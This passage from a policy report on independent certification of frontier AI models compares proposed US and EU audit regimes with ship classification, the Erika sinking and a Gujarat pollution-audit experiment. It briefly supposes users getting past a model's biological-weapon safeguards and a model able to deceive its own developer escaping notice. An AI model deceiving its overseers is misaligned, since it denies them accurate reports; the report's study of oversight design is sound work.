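The most immediate opening for outside assessors in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee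 of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards for their safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start a month before there is a standard to audit against. Each company will also write its own standards. The commitments that Stan lists name no auditor and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

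The accord also doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence and has no rule on conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A developer could even hire the firm that helped design its controls to assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system and would gain if only accredited assessors could do this work, but the gap in the accord exists regardless of that interest.

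A Norwegian certifier can take advantage of that gap. Anthropic could hire one this month and meet its commitment, but it could also meet the commitment by hiring a far less demanding firm. The accord therefore gives Anthropic no reason to prefer a strict certifier.

Political trust also matters. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much work on AI risk. An engineering certifier from Oslo would probably avoid that criticism but might be distrusted as a foreign company.

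### What the FRONTIER Act would license

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would replace this informal choice with direct authorisation by having the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees when it was introduced on 23 July and had recorded no further action by September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

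The bill requires two different outside checks for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in the previous 36 months.

A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year, it must hire a third party to audit whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor must have proven competence and no financial interest in the developer, but it doesn't need a licence.

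A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and risk management are adequate. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. An IVO would therefore have to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, whereas a DNV surveyor never has to decide whether a ship's cargo is worth the danger of the voyage.

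A new under secretary for AI security could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The plan would set out the applicant's tests, its methods and how it would prescribe fixes. An IVO would lose its licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to carry out the fixes it recommended.

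Once licensed, the IVO would work to these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The IVO sends an assessment report to the under secretary and the developer | At least every six months |
| The developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended fixes | 14 days after receiving the report |
| The IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate | 7 days after the developer's reply |
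| The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report | 30 days after receiving it |
| The IVO reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| The IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion |

The government and the developer would get each assessment report at the same time, which would leave the developer less room to negotiate over the wording. But an IVO could not stop a model on its own, the way DNV can suspend a ship's class. After a referral, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. The bill would also make IVOs immune from most lawsuits.

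The FRONTIER Act sets no nationality test for an IVO, its owners or its staff. It defines an IVO as a licensed organisation "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which seems to cover a Norwegian firm with a Californian client. Congress knows how to set conditions for foreign firms, because it did so for foreign classification societies in shipping law. However, the under secretary would write the detailed licensing rules and could use the requirements on funding and conflicts of interest to make entry harder for foreign firms.

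A foreign certifier could also take part without a licence, as a subcontractor. An IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, which takes on the same duties as the IVO, but the bill doesn't appear to require the subcontractor to have its own licence. A Norwegian firm could build a track record in the United States this way, although the American IVO would sign the report and decide what went into it.

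The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A foreign certifier would then need to persuade one federal office instead of several states, but it would have few alternatives if that office refused. Connecticut's pilot might survive, because developers join it by choice.

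Even if the same text passed quickly, the very large developers could wait about 18 months before retaining an IVO. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December 2027. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence that day, these developers would have until 28 December 2028 to retain one.

### What the EU requires of outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act applies to frontier developers that sell in Europe. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The act does not require an outside evaluator for every such model, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a commitment to outside evaluation. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the act.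 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. They can skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already met the code's requirements, or if they looked early enough and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

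External evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of evaluating models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect the developer's secrets. The code does not restrict evaluators by nationality or create a licence for them. The developer first judges who is suitable, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can disagree.

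The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the work. An expert the Commission appoints has more official standing than one the developer hires, but only for that evaluation. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The AI Act takes effect there only after the EEA's joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement and Norway carries it into national law. In 2025, the Norwegian government consulted on a bill to do this. Norway has no vote on EU legislation, but under the EEA agreement its designated certifiers can have the same standing across the single market as those of EU countries.

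Norwegian firms could therefore certify some high-risk AI systems, such as AI in medical devices, for the whole market. But the act does not use these designated bodies to certify general-purpose models. EEA membership may help a Norwegian certifier win medical-device makers as clients, but it gives the certifier no special status when assessing OpenAI.

### Certificates that already cross borders

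Accreditation is the most developed of the four forms of recognition for AI certificates. Anthropic, for example, holds an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI.

A national accreditation body checks the certifier, and accreditation bodies in other countries check that body. For example, ANAB, the American accreditation body, accredited Schellman, Anthropic's certifier. The Norwegian accreditation body could accredit an Oslo firm in the same way. The system exists so that a bank in Singapore can treat the two firms' certificates as equally reliable, and it doesn't require governments to negotiate a treaty about frontier AI first.

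The drawback is that the certificate covers only the company's procedures. As with the Common Criteria, countries accept a foreign certificate more readily when it requires less difficult technical judgement.

Private acceptance can favour domestic firms even without a nationality test. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. It combines AIUC-1 certification for AI agents, which includes quarterly technical tests, with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as data security. American customers know SOC 2 well. Licensed accounting firms perform the examinations, so a Norwegian engineering certifier would probably need an accounting partner to offer the same package.

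### A Norwegian report on a Californian developer

Suppose that in 2027 a developer in San Francisco hires a certifier in Oslo to assess a new model before release. The certifier finds that most of the developer's controls work, but that persistent users can get past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. It recommends delaying the release until the developer has fixed those safeguards.

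In Washington, the developer has met its commitment under the accord by hiring the firm. The report has no legal effect, no official has to read it, and the developer can release the model anyway. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The public might therefore learn that the Oslo firm was involved without learning what it recommended.

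If the FRONTIER Act were in force and the Oslo firm had a licence, the under secretary would receive the report at the same time as the developer. The developer would have to respond to the recommendation within two weeks and publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the firm judged the danger imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could block the release.

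Without a licence, the firm could still carry out the developer's annual compliance audit, but it would only check whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework included no specific commitments about persistent users, the developer could pass with the same weak safeguards.

The report would carry more weight in Brussels if the developer has signed the code of practice and the Oslo firm meets the code's criteria, because the firm's tests can then count as the external evaluation the code calls for. Signatories also agree to include available reports from their external evaluators in the safety documents they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. A regulator would therefore probably see the finding about biological weapons even if the developer disagreed with it. The AI Office would not have to accept the finding, but it could ask questions or commission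 its own tests, and the Commission could restrict the model. Being based in Oslo rather than New York would give the firm no extra authority in this process.

In Singapore, the Oslo firm's report would matter mainly to customers. The government has relied on voluntary frameworks and testing tools such as AI Verify, and does not require frontier developers to obtain a safety certificate. A bank could give the report legal force through a contract, for example by requiring the developer to fix any serious fault listed in it. If the developer refused, the bank could sue for breach.

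If the Oslo firm had evaluated a firewall under the Common Criteria instead, Singapore would have recognised the Norwegian certificate up to the agreed level. Singapore also has agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise cybersecurity labels on consumer devices such as smart-home products. Norway and Singapore could start with a similar agreement on a few repeatable AI tests. Neither the US government nor the developer would have to accept the results, but a developer that wanted to sell in both countries could take the tests only once.

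## Independence when the client chooses and pays the certifier

The developer in San Francisco will need another assessment when it finishes its next model. It can return to the Oslo firm that advised it to delay the last one, or it can look for a firm that finds fewer problems. The Oslo firm therefore writes its report knowing that advising a delay could lose it the client.

A certifier is independent if it can refuse a certificate and stay in business. Independence differs from honesty, which means reporting what the certifier found, and from competence, which means finding the defects that exist. An honest firm with a single client is not independent, because if it refuses the certificate it may lose the client and close, while the client goes to another certifier. A firm with thousands of clients can refuse any one of them and stay in business, but its surveyor may still overlook a crack.

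*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well, classifies assessors by contract. A company that checks itself is a first party, an assessor under contract to the company is a second party, and only an assessor with no such contract is a third party. By that definition, DNV is a second party to the Greek shipowner who hires it. The contract is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether an assessor can refuse approval without serious harm to itself. DNV can lose one Greek owner without much harm, while a non-profit that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to test its next model.

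### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier finds a fault that should cost its client the certificate. If it refuses, it loses the client. If it certifies anyway, it keeps the client but runs the risk that somebody will find out. A certifier that cared only about money would be lenient whenever

V > p × (R + L)

Here V is the value of keeping the client, p is the chance that the leniency is discovered, R is the business the certifier would then lose through harm to its reputation, and L is the damages it would have to pay.

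As a hypothetical example, suppose a client is worth $40 million to the certifier, the chance of exposure is 5%, and the resulting loss of reputation would cost $300 million. Ignoring liability for now, the expected loss from leniency is 5% of $300 million, or $15 million, so the certifier gains $25 million by being lenient. Refusal would be the better choice only if the chance of exposure rose above about 13%, or the loss of reputation above $800 million.

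De Bruyne similarly assumes that classification societies are profit maximisers able to weigh the costs and benefits of their actions. Many surveyors would refuse to certify a bad ship even if it lost their employer money. But if clients are free to choose, lenient firms will tend to take business from those that refuse, so the incentive to be lenient matters even when most certifiers are honest.

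The calculation also assumes that a client who is refused always leaves. If the chance of that were only one in four, refusing would cost the certifier $10 million on average, less than the $15 million it risks by being lenient. A rule that makes it harder for clients to leave can therefore make a certifier more independent, even if the client still pays.

### Class hopping and the rules against it

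Shipowners have long been able to escape a strict classification society by moving to a laxer one, a practice called class hopping. Insurers such as Gard discourage it through their policy terms, and IACS has rules for transfers between its members.

When an owner moves a ship to a new classification society, IACS's *PR1A* (2021) requires the new society to ask the old one for the ship's current survey status, which shows any overdue surveys and conditions of class. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* describes the surveys that follow. If the ship is 15 or more years old, the old society itself must carry out the overdue surveys and be satisfied with the repairs. The new society must also survey the ship, more thoroughly the older it is. From the age of 20, every ship needs a full special survey, the kind normally done every five years.

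If the Greek owner's bulk carrier were 16 years old, he could not get rid of the condition on its corroded frame by switching to another IACS society, because DNV would have to approve the repair before he left. That makes it safer for DNV to impose the condition.

The societies still compete for transfers. CRS, the Croatian member of IACS, explains the 15-year rule in a brochure that also advertises "a very reasonable pricing policy" and the individual attention of a small society. According to its *Transfer of Class FAQs*, ABS inspects older ships for free before a transfer, although its chief surveyor must specially approve ships that are both over 20 years old and above 80,000 deadweight tons. Neither offer is evidence of lax surveys. The weakness is that the rules hold an owner to the demands his old society has already made, but not to those it would have made at the next survey.

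### What the surveyors found on the Erika

The tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The French accident commission CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* traces the collapse to the No. 2 starboard ballast tank, one of the tanks that hold seawater to keep a ship stable. Surveyors had been finding corrosion in the No. 2 tanks for years.

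The ship was 24 years old and had been with four societies, all members of IACS: ClassNK, ABS, Bureau Veritas and finally RINA.

| Date | Society and place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas, Ravenna | The surveyor found the No. 2 ballast tanks in unacceptable condition, with steel up to 19% thinner than when new, and required replacements |
| February 1998 | RINA, Aliaga (Turkey) | A survey before a possible transfer found cracked frames, and deck plating that had lost 18% to 68% of its thickness; the surveyor judged the ship unacceptable without major repairs |
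| June 1998 | Bureau Veritas, Naples | The society issued a certificate for a few days so that the ship could reach a repair yard in Montenegro |
| June to August 1998 | RINA, Bijela (Montenegro) | RINA took over the ship, carried out the special survey during repairs and assigned its highest class |
| August 1999 | RINA, Genoa | The first part of the annual survey covered the engine and inert gas system but not the hull |
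| November 1999 | RINA, Augusta (Sicily) | The surveyor saw thinning in the beams under the deck at the No. 2 tanks but took no measurements; RINA allowed the owner until January to have them taken |

The *Erika* sank 18 days after the survey in Augusta. The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions* reports that RINA had restored the ship's full loading capacity after that survey. The capacity had been lower earlier in the month, at the owner's request, because of access restrictions. RINA thus let the ship carry a full load before anyone had measured the thinning steel.

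This looks like class hopping, since the owner left Bureau Veritas just as the strictest survey fell due. But RINA's surveyor at first rejected the ship, and the yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel before RINA accepted it. CPEM mostly criticises the quality of the work in Bijela. RINA and the owner had too little time to plan the survey, the yard's contractor measured too few points for a ship of that size, and the RINA surveyor was not always present during the repairs. These faults could have come from a wish to please a new client or from carelessness.

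RINA could be strict with the Erika's manager. It audited the manager in August 1999 at the request of the flag state, Malta, after inspectors had detained another of the manager's ships. RINA found serious failings and recommended suspending the manager's safety certification, but the decision was up to Malta, which did not act.

Inspectors who did not work for the owner also missed the weakness. Oil companies had their own inspectors vet the ship seven times in its last year or so, and none of them examined the structure of the ballast tanks. Having someone other than the owner pay the certifier would not have been enough unless someone also went into the tanks and measured the steel.

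The best evidence that RINA had been too lenient came afterwards, when it withdrew class from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000. MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000) reports that the withdrawals followed new internal checks, and that a spokesman said the owners had been unwilling or unable to reach high enough standards. Some of those ships were presumably no better a few months earlier, when RINA still certified them. RINA defended its handling of the Erika. In MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom*, its chief executive says RINA had no information about structural problems in the Erika's sister ships. CPEM likewise found that the societies that classed those ships had not exchanged information.

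Today's transfer rules might not have made much difference. Under them, Bureau Veritas would have had to approve any repairs it had already ordered. But it had extended the ship's certificate, so the special survey was probably not overdue when the owner left Bureau Veritas, and RINA carried out the full survey that the rules now require for a ship of that age.

### Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat

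An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes close to showing how the same pollution auditors would have behaved if someone other than the client had chosen and paid them. A shipwreck cannot show this about ship surveyors.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who took pollution readings on three visits and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant would cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings.

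Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the 233 factories in the treatment group by lot and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group, over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
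- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

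Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of factories above the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust), while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% of factories in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

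Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, but some still did. The group's auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no detectable change in air pollution. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These factories probably cut pollution most because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. It used closure notices or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against factories at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against those less than 50% over it.

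### Which change made the auditors honest

Duflo and colleagues tested all these changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But several audit firms worked for both groups of factories at once, and these firms reported more truthfully in the treatment group. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting better auditors. It also did not come from firms simply having more money, since a richer firm could have done better work for all its clients.

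The evidence for a separate effect is strongest for pay for accuracy. When it began in the second year, reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for the trend. The researchers did not randomise the timing, though, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The evidence for back-checks is tentative. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system began to report more accurately at factories under that system.

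There are no separate estimates of the effects of random assignment and the central pool. In the inequality, they remove most of V, because a factory can no longer reward an auditor with repeat business. But a factory could still offer a bribe, which is why Duflo and colleagues regard the parts as complementary. Back-checks raise p, but alone they would be weak, because an auditor looking for its next job would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent readings.

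The old system's failure matters as much for AI as the new system's success, because several proposals for AI rely mainly on the same kind of safeguards. The old system had licensing, limits on how long an auditor could keep a client and the threat of losing certification, yet more than a quarter of readings were still falsely reported as compliant.

### Who pays AI assessors now

Frontier developers generally choose their outside assessors, agree the terms with them and decide what they may examine. *Frontier AI auditing*, a 2026 paper by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and more than 30 others, describes most current assessments as relying on public information or on limited access that the developer controls by contract. AI Frontiers points out that developers would typically still select their own verifiers, and pay them, under the FRONTIER Act, the failed Californian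 bill SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot.

Controlling the scope of an assessment can be as useful to a developer as finding a lenient assessor. A developer worried about its model's knowledge of biology could commission a rigorous test of the model's hacking abilities and publish the result. The assessor could be honest, competent and willing to refuse certification, and the public would still learn nothing about the main danger. Classification societies mostly avoid this problem because they publish the list of what a surveyor must examine, and the owner cannot remove items such as the ballast tanks.

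Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER Act that compares the Act to financial auditing, where companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But companies do choose and pay their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how this arrangement failed at Enron, the American energy company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees.

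Many AI assessors are small, so a single large contract matters more to them. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an assessor can come to depend on regular work from one developer, and that staff who used to work for a developer may still hold shares in it. Philanthropy has provided some of the funding assessors need, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, has relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A developer could still decline to invite METR back.

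Brundage's own organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), avoids the problem by developing standards and arguing for audits without auditing anyone itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that at its launch in January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, and two organisations with a stake in how auditing develops, Fathom and the insurance start-up AIUC. An institute like this can criticise developers, but it cannot withhold certification from them because it does not certify anyone.

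The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, wants funders to build up independent assurance, especially in non-profits. It also recommends that professional bodies publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Assessors would then have more to lose by being lenient, whoever pays their fees.

### Whether reputation is enough

Fathom wants licensed organisations to compete for developers' business. A defender of that model can argue that a certifier sells only trust and could lose every client after one scandal. There is some evidence for this. According to Duflo and colleagues, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have charged somewhat more. They also accept that auditors have better incentives in markets with few audit firms, since each firm has more to lose.

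However, a certifier of frontier AI would have very few clients, which limits how much a scandal could cost it. Suppose it has n clients, each worth V, and no other work. The most it can lose is its entire business, n × V. With liability still at zero, leniency is profitable whenever V is greater than p × n × V, which means whenever the chance of exposure, p, is below 1/n.

A certifier with five developers as clients would therefore profit from leniency unless the chance of exposure was above 20%. An average IACS society classes about 4,800 ships. If each ship had a different owner, the threshold would be about 0.02%, and the society would have little reason to risk its reputation for one of them. But owners have fleets, and a society known to be strict may lose many owners at once, so leniency is more tempting than this figure suggests. Still, no shipowner matters to DNV as much as a single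 developer would matter to a specialist AI certifier. A certifier with only frontier developers as clients would also find it very hard to pass the EU's test of financial independence for classification societies.

A firm with a large business outside AI has more to lose. If DNV certified a dangerous model, shipowners and insurers might also start to doubt its ship certificates, and the $300 million in the invented example would be too low. Or they might decide that a mistake about software has nothing to do with ships. RINA is still among the ten largest societies despite the Erika and the court rulings that followed, which suggests that a society can survive even a disaster in its main business.

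Auditing and credit rating give further reasons for doubt. Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in accounting, but the prospect of losing it did not make the firm careful, and the Enron scandal destroyed the firm. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

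Some faults in AI models are also much more likely to be discovered than others. People start trying to get round a new model's safeguards on the day of its release, so a certifier that approved weak safeguards could be embarrassed within a week. But if a certifier was too lenient about a rarer danger, such as the model being able to deceive its own developer, nobody outside the company may ever find out. Concern for their reputations will therefore probably make certifiers strict about the faults that the public can find for itself, where a certificate adds least.

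The small number of developers would matter less if they could not turn to a more lenient certifier. If a law required the certificate and the government licensed only two or three strict certifiers, a developer refused by one would gain little by switching to another. But AI certifiers have no counterpart to the IACS transfer rules, so the second certifier would not necessarily learn what the first had found. Requiring a new certifier to obtain its predecessor's unresolved findings would cost little and would make it safer for certifiers to refuse a client.

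### Pooled funding and assigned assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose a system closer to the Gujarat reform. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run it. Assessors would leave a developer after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere.

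They estimate that each leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. AVERI's annual budget is about $460,000 per staff member, so at that rate one company's contribution would support about 20 to 110 people. Computing costs would reduce that number, but the fund could still pay for assessment organizations far larger than most of today's.

With a fund, an assessor that angered one developer could still work for the others. The fund would be more open to pressure from developers if contributions were voluntary. If five developers each paid a fifth of the budget and one threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund would have to stop defending the assessor or risk losing 20% of its income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would require a law.

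The proposal also lacks regular back-checks and pay for accuracy, the two parts of the Gujarat package that had some separate evidence behind them. Both would be harder to arrange for AI. An engineering college can remeasure a chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar result, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and paying them to agree might lead them to copy each other. Back-checks would work best for tests with a fixed procedure, such as measuring how often a given set of prompts defeats a safeguard. The number of assessments would not be an obstacle, since if six developers each had two a year, a second team could repeat all twelve.

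Random assignment needs enough qualified assessors to choose from. If only one firm can test for biological risks, drawing lots does nothing. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A government that licensed verifiers could start more simply, by letting developers pay the fee but choosing the firm for them.

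AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. That is a much better motive for accurate assessment than a fee from the developer. But today's specialist AI policies have low limits, so the insurer would have little of its own money at stake in a catastrophe.

Whoever pays the certifier, somebody also has to act on the reports. In Gujarat, truthful audits did little to change factories that had no reason to fear the regulator.

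## How overseers and standards are captured

The Gujarat reform worked partly because the regulator wanted accurate readings and cooperated with the researchers. A regulator that would rather not know which factories pollute can keep the old system.

A certifier has a conflict of interest when it gains by passing a client that it ought to fail. Regulatory capture affects the state that supervises the certifier or the standard that the certifier applies. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if an honest certifier, whose income didn't depend on the client, surveyed the same unsafe ship. If the ship would fail and be kept from sailing, the problem was the conflict of interest. If it would still pass because the rules are too weak, or fail but sail anyway because the flag state ignores the report, the problem lies with the rules or the state. Capture is only one possible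 explanation for such a problem, since a government may also neglect supervision because it lacks the money.

Industries can also capture the pool of experts. If nearly everyone who understands a technology works for the companies that make it, governments and rule-writers have to rely on those companies for advice.

### Registers that compete for shipowners

An open register earns fees from foreign owners, who can switch flags if they dislike its rules or taxes. A study by the anti-corruption group Transparency International found that the five largest open registers compete to impose the lowest taxes and regulatory costs (Climate Home News, 2018). A private American company runs the Marshall Islands' register, and by one estimate its payments supply about a tenth of the government's non-aid revenue.

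Such a state is in a weak position to supervise a classification society. It has few surveyors of its own and depends on the society's, so it may have nobody who can tell whether a survey was any good. It also loses income if strict surveys drive owners away. Smeele and Stevens note that some flag states lack both the resources and the desire to inspect ships. In the Erika case, the society was stricter than the state. RINA recommended suspending the manager's safety certification, and Malta did not act.

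But the largest open registers have fairly good records today. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detained their ships over three years. From 2023 to 2025, 2.5% of inspections of Bahamian ships led to detention, compared with 2.8% for Malta, 3.2% for the Marshall Islands, 4.4% for Liberia and 5.9% for Panama. All five flags are on the White List, though Panama is there only because the threshold is a generous 7%. Norway's rate was 1.3%, and Cameroon's, one of the highest, was 32%.

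A large register has a reason to stay on the White List, because only ships from listed flags can qualify as low-risk and so face fewer inspections. Competition for owners therefore doesn't always drive standards down, but some of the worst ships may just go elsewhere. *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance*, from the marine insurers' association IUMI, describes a steep rise between 2022 and 2025 in ships that use a country's flag without its permission. It attributes the rise to tougher sanctions enforcement and to reputable registers expelling ships in large numbers.

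### The societies as rule-writers

Each society writes its own class rules, but IACS members agree on minimum requirements that they all include in their rules. IACS issued 78 new or revised requirements, interpretations and recommendations in 2025, according to Marine Link.

The societies influence public law too. IMO conventions leave many details to the satisfaction of the flag state, and IACS publishes interpretations that settle them. Recently, IACS told an IMO sub-committee how it interprets the guidelines on fire-extinguishing systems for ships that run on methanol or ethanol. Its members will follow this interpretation for ships ordered from 2026 onwards when the flag state applies the guidelines. The flag state can instruct them otherwise in writing, but one without its own engineers is unlikely to do so.

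IACS has had consultative status at the IMO since 1969. In 2025, IACS and its members submitted 37 papers to the IMO and co-sponsored 20 more, according to IIMS's *IACS 2025 Annual Review published*.

None of this proves capture. The societies know more about ship structures than most governments do, and a shared minimum stops a shipyard from shopping around for the society that allows the thinnest steel. But the societies' clients are shipowners and shipyards, who pay for every extra tonne of steel, so the societies have a reason to agree on a low minimum.

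The wider complaint about the IMO is that shipping interests have too much say. Transparency International criticises the influence of industry and open registers, and delegates' lack of accountability. The 2018 study found that many member states let private shipowners, shipbuilders or commodity companies speak for them in working groups. It also found that the five big open registers provided 43.5% of the IMO's funding, largely because contributions depend mostly on fleet size. Prehn (2025), a dissertation on IMO decision-making, calls the belief that powerful states or companies capture such organisations "conventional wisdom". Prehn also notes that a majority at the IMO can adopt rules that countries enforce even against the ships of states that voted no. A single captured flag state therefore cannot exempt its own fleet.

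### The competition case against IACS

In 2009 the European Commission investigated whether the societies had used their joint work to keep out rivals. According to its *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009), it was concerned that IACS might have prevented other societies from joining, taking part in its technical working groups and seeing the background documents for its rules.

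IACS disputed the assessment but offered commitments, which were to last five years (European Commission, 2009). The Commission made them binding on 14 October 2009 and closed the case without deciding whether IACS had broken competition law. If IACS broke its commitments, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its turnover without having to prove that it had violated competition law.

The text of the commitments, IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, shows how a closed rule-writing body can open up. IACS promised to:

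- admit any society that met published criteria, and let an independent board hear appeals;
- publish its technical resolutions and the documents behind them, for any society to use free of charge;
- let outsiders join working groups, with the same information and the same chance to speak as members;
- have accredited outside auditors, instead of its own staff, check the societies' quality systems.

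The members kept some control. Only they could decide what a working group would recommend for adoption, and each society could choose its own outside auditor.

The competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, says in Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS pledges on ship classification* that the decision "opens up the ship classification market". The Indian, Croatian, Polish and Turkish societies have since become full members of IACS, but the association still dominates the market.

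The Commission's case against IACS was about exclusion, and it did not accuse IACS of writing lax rules. Loosening entry criteria to admit competent newcomers can also let in societies that would pass almost any ship, and tightening the criteria again can keep out the competent newcomers.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

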